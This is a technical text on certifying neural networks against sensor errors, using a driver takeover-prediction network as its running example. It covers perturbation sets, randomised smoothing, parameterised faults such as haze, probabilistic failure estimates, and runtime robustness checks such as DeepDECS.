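In the earlier example, a network outputs "slow" whenever the two lane distances add up to more than 3.52 m, although the true sum is always 3.50 m. A camera that points 0.1° too far to one side makes one distance 1.7 cm too large and the other 1.7 cm too small. A box with limits of ±1.7 cm also includes the case in which both are too large, so the sum reaches 3.534 m and the proof fails. If we also require the two errors to add up to between −0.5 and +0.5 cm, the sum cannot exceed 3.505 m and the label holds. But if a heavy load lowers the camera, both distances become 4 cm too large and the sum is 3.58 m. The constraint excludes that fault, so the certificate does not apply to a loaded car. A deployer must check that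 the car has no faults that the constraint excludes.

For errors that follow a bell curve, an ellipsoid is a more natural shape:

(x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x) ≤ c²

The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each feature's error and the covariance of each pair, and c sets the size of the ellipsoid. For a linear classifier, the largest change in the score is c times the score's standard deviation. In the earlier toy example, the error in each feature had a standard deviation of 0.03, and the margin was 0.1. With c = 3, the score can rise by up to 0.27 if the two errors are always equal, 0.20 if they are independent, and 0.09 if they are always equal and opposite. The label holds throughout the ellipsoid only in the last case, because the other two rises exceed the margin.

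The right value of c depends on the number of features. With two features, an ellipsoid with c = 3 contains 98.9% of the errors, but with 25 it contains only about 0.1%. To contain 99% of the errors in 25 features, c has to be about 6.7.

Marabou cannot process the ellipsoid's curved surface directly. An engineer can instead write the error as Lu, where L is a matrix with LLᵀ = Σ, and place L in front of the network as an extra linear layer. The verifier then lets each entry of u vary between −c and c. The resulting tilted box contains the whole ellipsoid, so a proof over the box also covers the ellipsoid. But with 25 features, the box's corners are five times as far out as the ellipsoid's surface, measured in u, so the proof may fail even when the label holds throughout the ellipsoid.

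For 25 features, Σ has 325 separate entries, and a few test drives cannot determine them all well. For sensor errors, Σ has to come from the differences between measured and true values. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* describes a 2021 method by Erdemir and colleagues, used for detecting malware and spam, that shapes the set by correlations in the data. In a car, those correlations show how drivers and roads vary. Drivers may keep longer distances at higher speeds, but an error in the speed sensor need not come with an error in the radar.

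### Enlarging the box until the proof fails

A developer may want a certificate before anyone has chosen the sensors. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system, MaRVeL, searches for a maximal box around an input. A box is maximal if the label stays the same throughout it and moving any side outwards would include a counterexample.

MaRVeL starts with a box that contains only the input itself. In each round, an exact solver checks the current box and returns its weakest points, where the correct class has the smallest lead over another class. The program then expands the box away from those points. If it finds a counterexample, it goes back to the last proved box and fixes the sides whose expansion let the counterexample in. The search ends when every side is fixed or progress is too slow. The solver has always proved the final box, but the box may not be fully maximal because the search uses shortcuts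 to stay practical.

In a small example with two features, both between −1 and 1, the input was (0.075, 0.93). The final box allowed the first feature to fall by 0.01 or rise by 0.80, and the second to fall by 0.28 or rise by 0.07, to the end of its range. A uniform radius could not express these differences because it sets the same limit for both features in both directions.

Over 12 networks for images and PDF malware, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 2.6 times as wide as the largest uniform balls that an exact verifier could certify. They were about five times as wide as boxes from earlier methods that used faster but less exact verifiers. For the networks without image-processing layers, the search took an average of 34 minutes per input. At that speed, 2,500 inputs would take 59 days on one machine, although the takeover network is smaller than any of these networks.

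A deployer would afterwards check whether the sensor limits fit inside the maximal box. If they do, the certificate covers them. If they don't, the network may still be robust to the sensor errors, because an input usually has many maximal boxes. In the toy classifier, the label holds if the upward limits a for the pupil feature and b for the speed feature satisfy

2a + b ≤ 0.1

A search for the largest total width would choose a = 0 and b = 0.1, because speed affects the score less. If the sensors can raise the pupil feature by 0.02 and the speed feature by 0.05, the score rises by at most 0.09 and the label does not change, but the box found by the search allows no upward pupil error. Once the sensor limits are known, verifying them directly is therefore better. Maximal boxes are more useful before then, to show which features need an accurate sensor.

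### Smoothing with noise for each feature

Randomised smoothing needs no verifier. It turns the network f into a new classifier g, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian and has standard deviation wᵢ in feature i, the label of g cannot change as long as

√( ((x′₁ − x₁)/w₁)² + … + ((x′₂₅ − x₂₅)/w₂₅)² ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. This region is an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the features. If p = 0.975, then Φ⁻¹(p) = 1.96. With noise of 0.1 mm in pupil size and 2 mph in speed, the certificate allows an error of 0.196 mm in pupil size alone or 3.9 mph in speed alone, but not both together.

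*BARS*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, applies this method to systems that detect attacks in network traffic. The features in these systems measure different things, such as a connection's duration and its number of packets, so adding the same noise to every feature works poorly. BARS first adjusts the shape of the noise so that the noisy copies lie close to the boundary between the labels, then adjusts the noise's overall scale to give the largest average radius. On one attack dataset, this raised the average radius from 0.20 with equal noise to 0.42. Certifying 1,000 inputs took 20 seconds, compared with almost four hours for one complete verifier. The average covers all features, so a wide allowance in a feature that the classifier hardly uses can also raise it.

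BARS adds noise as part of the proof and chooses it to suit the classifier, without any information about the sensor's measurement errors. Most of this noise falls outside the certified region. For example, suppose all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, and the user accepts a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. The right-hand side of the condition is then about 3.2. With 25 features, a typical draw of the noise has a length of about 5 on the same scale, and fewer than one draw in 200 falls inside the region. A supplier who writes "certified with 0.1 mm of noise" has therefore not shown that every error of a sensor with 0.1 mm of noise leaves the label unchanged.

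To cover a box of sensor errors, the ellipsoid has to reach the box's corners. If the largest error in each of the 25 features is aᵢ, and the noise is proportional to it, the condition becomes

5 × aᵢ/wᵢ ≤ 3.2

In each feature, the added noise must have a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the largest sensor error. A network trained without such noise may lose much of its accuracy, so developers usually train the network on noisy data first. BARS gives no certificate if so few noisy copies agree on a label that the lower bound p is below one half.

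The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so the car has to run g instead of the original network. BARS uses 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 to certify it. For the takeover network, 10,000 runs take about 12 million multiplications, which a modern processor can handle easily. A large image network could require too much computation for this to be practical.

Huang, Chu and colleagues, in *COMMIT* (2025), applied smoothing to networks that combine a camera with a lidar, a laser scanner, to locate the car ahead. The method allows different amounts of noise for the two sensors. It certifies that the network still detects the car ahead, and places it accurately enough, when that car turns by up to 30° or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 m away. Huang and colleagues divided the range of angles into 600 steps of 0.1° and ran 1,000 noisy copies at each step.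 The noise extends each result to the untested angles in between, provided that

√( (M_camera/σ_camera)² + (M_lidar/σ_lidar)² )

is small enough, where M is the largest change in the sensor's data between an angle and the nearest tested one, and σ is the added noise. The role of the noise is to bridge the gaps between the tests. The experiments used the same σ for both sensors, so they do not show how much the separate settings help.

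The test covered 62 simulated scenes. For rotations of up to 30°, COMMIT certified the following:

| Network | Sensors | Detection with at least 80% confidence | Accurate position and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 76% | 0% |
| SECOND | lidar | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50% | 53% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues report certified detection in all scenes and certified accuracy in 53% of them, but for two different networks. A car needs both guarantees from the same network, and CLOCs can provide both in at most half of the scenes. The rotation is a real change in the traffic rather than a sensor error, so the certificate does not cover a misaligned camera or a failing lidar.

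### Physical parameters

A single fault often changes many inputs through one physical quantity. In that case the verifier can vary the quantity and compute the inputs from it, as Elboher and colleagues did with brightness. A lowered camera, for example, multiplies both measured lane distances by the same factor k:

x′_left = k · x_left and x′_right = k · x_right, with k between 1 and 1.024

The perturbation set is now a line segment instead of a rectangle. Similar parameters could represent tyre wear, radar delay, and horizontal and vertical gaze offset, so half a dozen numbers might replace 25 separate limits.

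Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, did this for haze in pictures of speed-limit signs. The team included Grese and Pasareanu, who also verified the takeover network. The haze has a colour C and a density ε between 0 and 1, and changes each pixel x to

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

For a given picture this equation is linear in ε, so Marabou can handle it. Paterson and colleagues extended Marabou for this purpose and searched for the density at which the label changes. For two small networks, A and B, their examples include:

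| Picture | Uniform limit, A | Uniform limit, B | Haze limit, A | Haze limit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

For pictures 4 and 52, network B withstands larger uniform changes but network A withstands more haze. For pictures 114 and 47, the networks have equal uniform limits but different haze limits. A deployer who chose a network by its uniform limit would sometimes pick the one that withstands less haze. Paterson and colleagues' table includes only six selected pictures of the 30 they verified, so it does not show how often this happens.

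In all 30 pictures, ordinary testing found the same haze limit as the formal proof. When a fault has only one parameter, closely spaced tests leave only small gaps where a counterexample could exist, although only the proof rules one out. A deployer can therefore start with tests for such faults and reserve the verifier for combinations of faults.

Other changes are harder to express. The paper's formula for contrast divides by 1 − ε, so it is not linear in ε, and Paterson and colleagues tested contrast and blur without proving robustness to them. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses smoothing for such changes, adding the noise to the parameter that controls the change instead of to the pixels. This is simplest when applying a change twice has the same effect as applying it once with another setting, as with blur. Rotation lacks this property because each rotation estimates new pixel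 values from neighbouring ones, so the proof must also bound the resulting error. On ImageNet photographs, the method certified correct labels for 30.4% of test images under any rotation of up to 30°.

A certificate over a parameter covers only the perturbations that the parameter's equation describes. The haze formula assumes equally dense haze everywhere, while real haze thickens with distance. Similarly, a certificate for the factor k holds only if the two lane distances grow in exact proportion, and a millimetre of noise breaks that proportion. A practical set therefore combines the parameters with a small box that bounds the remaining perturbations, and this combined set is harder to certify than either part alone.

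### From the raw signal to the label

The most complete option is to verify the feature extraction together with the network. The perturbation set then consists of errors in individual readings, and nobody has to work out how they change the features. If E is the extraction software and f the network, the property is

f(E(s′)) = f(E(s)) for every permitted signal s′

A verifier can process E if it consists of the operations found in ReLU networks. An average of 600 pupil readings is a weighted sum, so it can be added as a layer in front of the network, as can many smoothing filters. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) similarly placed an image generator in front of a driving network and used α,β-CROWN to verify the two as one. The generator turns a few numbers into a road image, so the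 verifier works with far fewer inputs. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

Discontinuous steps are a greater obstacle. Outlier replacement either keeps or replaces each reading, so 600 readings have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations. This is usually not a problem, because readings far from the threshold have only one possible outcome. But if a driver's pupil size stays close to the threshold, every reading could be either kept or replaced. Fixation detection involves many more such decisions. Measures such as RMSSD also contain squares and a square root, which Marabou's linear constraints cannot express. No published certificate seems to cover a takeover network together with its feature extraction.

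Limiting the error of each reading separately also loses the benefit of averaging. If each of the 600 pupil readings can be off by up to 0.1 mm, the verifier has to cover the case where all of them are 0.1 mm too large, which makes the average 0.1 mm too large as well. To keep the benefit, the engineer has to limit the average error too, for example to 0.05 mm. Random noise can exceed any such limit, so the certificate then depends on the probability that the noise stays within it.

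Splitting the proof into two steps is a compromise that takes less computation. An engineer first calculates the largest change that the raw errors can cause in each feature, and a verifier then checks the network over a box with those limits. The result is valid but may be too cautious, because the box does not account for the links between features that share a signal.

### Counterexamples that an expert would dismiss

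Some counterexamples reveal no fault in the network. An expert may reject one because the sensors could never produce that input, or because the new label is as reasonable as the old one.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), measured how often the new label is reasonable. They ran α,β-CROWN on networks that recognise handwritten digits or objects in small photographs, and collected the counterexamples. A verifier might, for instance, turn a 0 into an image that also looks like a 6. To judge thousands of images, the researchers used groups of 9 and 13 other networks as a substitute for an expert, and accepted any label that about 30% of the group chose. They then checked the results by hand for one network of each type:

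| Images | Counterexamples | False alarms according to the group | False alarms according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| Photographs | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports the researchers' rate for digits as 12.86%, but its counts give 11.4%. False alarms are common enough to matter, but about nine in ten counterexamples were real errors.

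Afzal and colleagues then told the verifier to accept every label they considered reasonable for the original image. For the digits, the false-alarm rate on the hand-checked network fell to 3.2%. The number of images with a complete proof rose only from 294 to 307, and the increase across all the digit tests was between 4 and 14%. Most of the remaining images had no certificate because the networks made real mistakes near them.

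These false alarms come from the label the property requires, not from the input, so a smaller perturbation set would not reliably remove them. The remedy is a less strict property, such as Grese and Pasareanu's targeted robustness.

A perturbation set that fits the sensors removes the other false alarms, which have impossible inputs. The study did not measure how common these are, and its rates may be a poor guide for driver data. Almost any small change to the pixels gives a possible image, but a small change to 25 linked features can easily give a combination that no drive produces. A list of 25 numbers is also harder to judge than a picture of a digit, so the expert needs the counterexample in physical units.

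Tighter limits remove false alarms, but limits that are too tight also remove genuine counterexamples. For example, a physiologist might dismiss a counterexample in which one pupil grows while the other shrinks, although an eye tracker can produce those readings. Whoever rules out a counterexample therefore has to understand both the sensor and the driver. If a team adds constraints one by one until the proof succeeds, a deployer should ask for the measurement that justifies each one, preferably made before the team saw the counterexample.

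## Estimating failure probability when errors have no usable bound

For some sensor errors, no perturbation set can produce a useful certificate. In the earlier mean-filling example, losing the pupil data moved a "slow" driver from (1.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). The same loss moves a second driver, at (0.2, 0.5) with the label "medium", to the same point. The network can give this point only one label, so at least one driver's label has to change. Retraining cannot solve this, because only the lost channel distinguished the two drivers.

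Artefacts such as missed heartbeats cause a related problem. Their errors can be heavy-tailed, so very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose 1% of errors fall outside a box and the deployer wants to reduce this to 0.01%. The box must be only 1.5 times as wide if the errors follow a bell curve, but ten times as wide if the chance of an error larger than *a* falls in proportion to 1/*a*². As the box grows, it soon contains the feature values of drivers whose correct labels differ, and a network that kept one label throughout the box would be wrong about many of them.

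### The probability that a prediction changes

A deployer can instead estimate how often real errors change the label. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) argues that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy. The paper calls a network probabilistically robust if it is robust with probability at least 1 − ε over the distribution of its real inputs.

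Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, apply the idea to single predictions. For an input x and a random error e, the flip probability is

P(flip) = ∫ L(x, e) · pₓ(e) de

where L is 1 if the error changes the label and 0 if it does not, and pₓ is the distribution of errors at that input. They call 1 − P(flip) the "real-world-robustness" of the prediction. (Their printed formula also divides by the integral of L, which seems to be a misprint, since neither their explanation nor their procedure does so.)

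The error distribution may differ from input to input. For example, a temperature sensor may be noisier at high temperatures, and a percentage can't fall below zero. For a categorical feature such as lane type, the user specifies the probability of mistaking each category for each of the others. For a network that predicts takeover time in seconds, the user would choose a threshold and count only larger changes in the prediction as failures. As with a label certificate, the method compares the new prediction with the original one, which may itself be wrong.

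The estimation has three steps:

1. Write a function that returns random errors from the distribution.
2. Draw many errors and add each one to the input.
3. Run the network on every altered input and count the share of changed labels.

The error-injection procedure from the section on feature extraction can supply the altered inputs for a takeover network. The deployer then does not need a formula for the distribution in feature space, and jumps caused by lost channels or split fixations appear about as often as they do in the injected data.

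### Iris flowers, radar echoes and fog

Scher and Trügler compared the flip probability with the distance to the nearest counterexample, which is the distance that a certified radius measures. They used two standard datasets, one of iris flowers and one of radar echoes from the ionosphere, and drew 10,000 errors for each test input. The two measures ranked the inputs differently. An input close to a small region with another label can have the same flip probability as an input further from a large one. Correlation between the errors in different features also affected the results for the iris data, but made little difference for the ionosphere data.

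Scher and Trügler's third test used a network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport is below 10 km. The weather data include ten alternative versions of each hour, which show how uncertain the values are and how their errors are related. From these versions, they computed a separate error distribution for every hour. The flip probability was close to zero for many predictions and above 50% for none.

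The 50% limit on the flip probability assumes that errors are symmetric around zero and that the boundary between the labels is flat, so at least half of the errors leave the input on its own side. Losing a channel causes an asymmetric error, which in the toy example changes the first driver's label every time. Ten versions are also too few to describe the joint errors of ten variables, because the covariance estimated from them always has at least one direction with no error.

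Scher and Trügler warn that the method suits only inputs with few features, because no practical number of samples can explore a large space. For the estimate itself, this is too pessimistic. With n independent samples, its standard error is

√( P(1 − P) / n )

which does not depend on the number of features. If the true flip probability is 1%, 10,000 samples give an error of about 0.1 percentage points for 25 features or 3,000. Their own 20 repeated runs on the ionosphere data, with 32 features, agreed almost perfectly. But more features do make it harder to model how the errors occur together. Scher and Trügler suggest reducing the features to a few main directions of variation, but point out that this could miss independent noise.

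### How many trials a small probability needs

If the label never changes in n independent trials, the true flip probability may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n trials without a change would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 trials produce no flips, the upper bound on the flip probability is 3 in 10,000. To show that the probability is below one in a million, a deployer needs about three million trials without a flip. One flip in n trials raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same calculation in the form n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R), where ψ is the confidence and R is the share of cases the result should cover.

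Estimating a small probability takes more trials than bounding it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% requires about 10ʳ⁺² samples. For a probability of one in a million, that is about 100 million samples, enough to observe about 100 failures.

A modern processor can run the takeover network three million times in seconds, but recordings of real errors are scarce. If a deployer has recorded 500 independent windows, three million simulated trials reuse the same 500 errors. A fault that affects one window in 10,000 is probably not among them, and its absence shows only that it affects fewer than about 0.6% of windows (3/500). Recording three million separate ten-second windows would take about 8,300 hours of driving.

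The inputs also need to be a random sample. The 3/n bound applies to the average failure probability over the driving situations the deployer sampled, so three million trials on one recording of a quiet motorway provide little evidence about a shoulder check in town.

### Errors that last for many predictions

A car that makes ten predictions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each prediction has a one-in-a-million chance of a changed label, the expected number of changed labels is 0.036 an hour, or about one every 28 hours. This average is correct even if the predictions depend on one another, but the dependence affects when the changes occur.

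A takeover network with a ten-second window reuses 99% of its readings from one prediction to the next, so a missed heartbeat or a burst of lost eye data affects the input to about 100 predictions. The same rate of 0.036 changed labels an hour could therefore mean a single changed label every 28 hours or a ten-second burst of them about every 2,800 hours. A single wrong label may do no harm if the next one corrects it, but ten seconds of wrong labels could cover the entire takeover.

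Dependence also weakens the evidence from a test drive. Suppose the label never changes in three million consecutive predictions, which take 83 hours. The bound depends on how long the errors last:

| Duration of an error | Independent trials in 83 hours | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| one prediction | 3,000,000 | 1 in a million predictions |
| ten seconds | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 windows |
| a one-hour drive | 83 | 1 in 28 drives |

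The last row applies to a gaze offset from crooked glasses, which stays roughly the same for a whole drive, so more predictions per second would not reduce it.

Voting over time has the same weakness. If each prediction has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of five wrong predictions in a row is one in ten billion. If an offset causes the error, all five are wrong together, and the chance stays close to 1%.

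### Searching for rare failures

Statisticians have developed ways to estimate small probabilities with fewer runs. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts one of them, adaptive multi-level splitting, to neural networks. The method needs a measure of how close an input is to failure. For a classifier, this can be the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class, so the label changes when the difference reaches zero.

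The program draws 1,000 errors, say, and keeps the 100 that bring the network closest to failure. It copies these until it has 1,000 again, then moves each copy by small random steps, accepting only steps that stay above the level reached so far and follow the original error distribution. It then keeps the best tenth of the new set, and so on. Each level has a probability of 0.1, given the one before. If the label changes after six levels, the estimate is

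0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

With ten random steps per copy, this takes about 51,000 runs of the network. Under ideal conditions the standard error is 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need over 18 million runs to match that precision. The search also produces examples of errors that change the label. It would never end if no such errors existed, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report zero, which is a statistical result and not a proof.

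Another approach, importance sampling, draws errors from a distribution in which failures are more common and gives each failure a lower weight to compensate. It can miss a whole type of failure. In an example with three separate failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows that an existing method can miss the third region and give a biased probability. A takeover network could also have several failure regions, for example one for gaze offsets and another for delayed distance readings. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with subset simulation, which uses nested events like multi-level splitting.

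Multi-level splitting works best when errors can approach failure gradually, but a channel is either lost or not. It is simpler to treat each such fault separately and add up the results:

P(flip) = P(fault 1) · P(flip given fault 1) + P(fault 2) · P(flip given fault 2) + …

Here the faults must not overlap, and one of the cases is "no fault". If one window in 1,000 loses all eye data and this changes the label in 20% of those windows, the fault adds 2 in 10,000 to the failure probability. That is already 200 times one in a million, and finding it requires no rare-event method.

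### Combining a proof with a probability

A certificate can supply part of the probability. If a verifier has proved that no error in a set S changes the label, only errors outside S can do so:

P(flip) ≤ P(error outside S)

For a uniform ball in 25 dimensions this bound is often useless, because noise comparable to the radius almost always leaves the ball. It works better with a set that fits the sensors. If one error in 1,000 falls outside S, the flip probability is at most one in 1,000. The deployer can improve this by sampling only errors outside S. If 3,000 of them leave the label unchanged, the chance of a flip outside S is at most about one in 1,000, so the overall bound is

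0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

with 95% confidence. The proof has reduced the number of trials from three million to 3,000. But sampling outside S requires a model of unusually large errors, which is the part of the distribution that a deployer knows least about. Mangal and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour, in which a verifier identifies every region that might contain failures and importance sampling estimates how likely they are.

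Newer methods divide the input space into many sets instead of one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume bell-curve errors and cut the space into boxes. A verifier labels each box safe, unsafe or undecided, and the program keeps splitting the undecided box with the highest probability. The result is a range:

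P(safe boxes) ≤ P(correct behaviour) ≤ 1 − P(unsafe boxes)

Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu aircraft networks with five inputs each. For one, they proved that the probability of correct behaviour was between 98.5% and 100%. The gap between the lower and upper limits was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points across the nine networks, and 8 to 65 points for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. The takeover network has 25 inputs, and claiming a failure probability of one in a million would need a gap thousands of times smaller. Li and colleagues also replace the unbounded bell curve with a large region that contains, for example, 99.999% of the errors. The omitted 0.001% is ten in a million, so a one-in-a-million claim would need a larger region.

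*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the problem by the two states of each ReLU unit instead of dividing up the inputs, which helps when there are many inputs. On a language benchmark with 30 inputs, the better of its two versions settled 99.8% of the queries within two minutes each. An earlier program that divides up the inputs, from *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024), settled 41.5%. On ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, the earlier program settled more, 92% against 48%. The takeover network has 25 inputs, close to the language benchmark's 30, so the newer method may be practical there. However, the queries tested only whether the network was right with a probability of at least 95%.

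Boetius and colleagues distinguish "sound" methods, whose bounds are certain, from "probably sound" ones, whose bounds hold with a stated confidence. Their program is sound. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound in theory, but in their experiments they estimated the probability of each branch by sampling, so the published results are only probably sound, with confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases. Even a sound bound is certain only for the error distribution the user entered.

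These methods treat one prediction at a time. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, obtain a bound for a whole run, even if errors persist. Put simply, they record the largest sensor error in each of N runs and sort these values. A new run's largest error stays below the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 runs and α = 5%, that is the 95th value. A worst-case proof then shows where the vehicle can go if every error stays below this limit, so

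P(the whole run stays within the proved limits) ≥ 1 − α

Each run counts as one observation, so the errors within it may depend on one another in any way, but the new run must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Geng and colleagues keep the error limits narrow by computing them separately for different regions, such as parts of a hill where the camera performs worse. In a simulation of a car on a hill, 95.2% of 2,000 test runs stayed within the limits of their tightest version. On the road, a 95% guarantee would allow one drive in 20 to exceed its limits. To reduce that to one in a million, the method would need at least 999,999 recorded runs.

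### What happens when the error distribution is wrong

The three kinds of evidence depend on different assumptions:

| | Certificate | Flip probability | Proof combined with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be assumed? | every error lies in the set | the full error distribution and representative inputs | the probability of errors outside the set |
| What if the distribution is wrong? | no effect while errors stay in the set | the estimate may be far too low | only a wrong probability outside the set matters |
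| Is an attacker covered? | yes, inside the set | no | only inside the set |

Estimates of small failure probabilities are very sensitive to the assumed noise. Suppose bell-curve noise has a one-in-a-million chance of changing a linear classifier's output. If the noise's true standard deviation is 20% larger than the deployer measured, the chance is about 37 in a million. Franceschi and colleagues show that the effect of correlated noise depends on its spread in the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive. Measuring each sensor's noise separately is therefore not enough.

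The distribution of errors doesn't matter when there is an attacker, because someone who finds one harmful error can repeat it at will. A certificate protects against this only if the attacker cannot push the features outside the certified set, so it doesn't protect against someone who covers the camera.

When the error distribution is uncertain, one option is to consider many distributions. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a network's robustness as the lowest probability of a correct label under any distribution in a chosen family. For the takeover network, the family might include every constant gaze offset up to 3° and every plausible correlation between readings. If the family includes distributions that always produce the same error, the measure can fall to the worst case that a certificate addresses.

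In practice, Wang and colleagues search Gaussian mixtures for the most harmful distribution. The search may miss a worse distribution than the one it finds, so its result is not a guaranteed lower limit. Their definition also assumes that all errors fall within a ball of fixed size, so a deployer has to account separately for larger errors, such as a lost channel.

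## Using certificates in a moving vehicle

A certificate covers the neighbourhood of one recorded input, but a moving car keeps producing new inputs. Suppose a feature is the average of the last ten seconds and the car makes ten predictions a second. If the readings that enter the window differ from those that leave it by one standard deviation, the normalised feature moves by 0.01 with each prediction. After 0.3 seconds it has moved by 0.03, which is more than the verified takeover network's mean certified radius of 0.0265.

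A new drive is also unlikely to fall inside an existing ball by chance. If the 25 features were independent and normally distributed, two drives would differ by less than 0.0265 in a given feature about 1.5% of the time, and in all 25 features less than once in 10⁴⁵ cases. Real features are correlated, so the true chance is much higher, but 2,500 balls still leave most of the space uncovered.

In Safe-SCAD, the project behind the takeover network, the car can either look up whether a new input lies in a region that a verifier checked in advance, or check the robustness of each new input while driving.

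### Looking up a verified region

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes the lookup as part of a system that keeps drivers attentive. Software combines DeepTake's predictions with the car's speed and rates the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller then chooses alerts and may slow the car down. If the feature vector lies outside the regions the verifier found robust, the software lowers the driver's rating. An attentive driver may then get an unnecessary alert, but the car relies less on a doubtful prediction that the driver will respond quickly.

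The lookup needs little computation, since comparing 25 features with each of the roughly 5,170 regions kept in the 2021 analysis takes about 130,000 simple comparisons. The stored regions must have the shape that the verifier checked, which the published radii do not guarantee. They must also come from an analysis of the network in the car, but Calinescu and colleagues planned to combine DeepTake's predictions with an analysis that appears to be of the separate 21-18-11 network.

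This part of the system was still under development in 2021, and apparently no one has published how often a new drive falls inside a verified region. If that rarely happens, the software will lower almost every rating, and drivers may learn to ignore the alerts.

### Checking each new input

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that runs two checks on each input as it arrives. An input passes the confidence check if the network's calibrated probability for its predicted class is at least 0.8. It passes the robustness check if no change within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 can alter the label.

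A network can include the robustness check as an extra output based on a Lipschitz constant. Estimates of that constant are usually too high, so an input may fail the check even though its label is robust.

On a laptop, the confidence check took 0.2 ms per prediction, and both checks together took 110.2 ms for the driver network. Calinescu and colleagues point out that UN rules give a Level 3 car 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable. But a car that makes ten predictions a second has only 100 ms for each, so this laptop could not run both checks on every prediction.

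A robustness check proves only that the label is constant within a ball around the measured feature vector, which may differ from the true one. If the sensor error is smaller than the ball's radius, the true vector is inside the ball, and an exact sensor would have led to the same label. The proof does not cover the true vector if the error is larger.

A passed check can therefore be misleading. In the earlier mean-filling example, losing the pupil data moved a "slow" driver's vector from (1.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), where the toy classifier outputs "medium". The score there is 2.1 below the threshold, so the nearest vector with another label is 2.1/√5 = 0.94 away, and the input passes a check with a radius of 0.05. That distance is only 0.40 at the driver's true vector, so the wrong label is more robust than the right one.

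Smaller errors can exceed the radius too. If the developers scaled the inputs as in DeepTake, a radius of 0.05 allows at most 48 pixels of error in horizontal gaze position, and only if the other features have no error. A gaze offset of 1.0° on the simulator's monitor is larger than that.

### How DeepDECS turns checks into probabilities

DeepDECS can still use a ball that is smaller than the sensor error, because it treats a passed check as a sign that the prediction is probably right and then measures how reliable that sign is. According to the University of York's *combined verification* page, the aim is for the controller to act confidently on trustworthy predictions and cautiously on the rest.

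The paper's main example is a robot that travels between waypoints and predicts whether it is on a collision course with another moving object. The first step is to split the 49,000 test inputs by the result of the confidence check. The second is to build a confusion matrix for each part, which counts how often the network gives each label to each true class:

| True situation | Prediction | Passed the check | Failed the check |
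|---|---|---|---|
| collision course | collision course | 2,302 | 2,786 |
| collision course | clear | 180 | 353 |
| clear | collision course | 1,266 | 8,447 |
| clear | clear | 25,095 | 8,571 |

The network was right about 95% of the inputs that passed and 56% of those that failed.

The third step turns the counts into probabilities:

P(prediction and check result, given the true class) = count / all test inputs of that class

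There are 5,621 inputs on a collision course, so the chance that the network misses a collision course and the input still passes the check is 180/5,621, or 3.2%. (The paper's worked example divides by the number of inputs in each part instead. The probabilities for each class then add up to 2, so anyone who reuses the method should follow the general formula.)

The probabilities then go into a Markov model, which lists the possible states of a system and the probability of moving between them. An engineer first writes the model as if the network were always right, and a program then adds the network's mistakes. In the robot's model, the probability that another object is nearby is 0.8, and if so, the probability that the robot is on a collision course is 0.25. The robot can drive on, which takes 9.95 time units, or wait for 5 units and look again.

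The last step is to search for a good controller, here a rule for when to wait. PRISM, a program that analyses Markov models, computes the collision probability and journey time for each candidate. DeepDECS rejects every rule with less than a 90% chance of a collision-free journey. Of the rest, it keeps those that no other rule beats on both safety and time.

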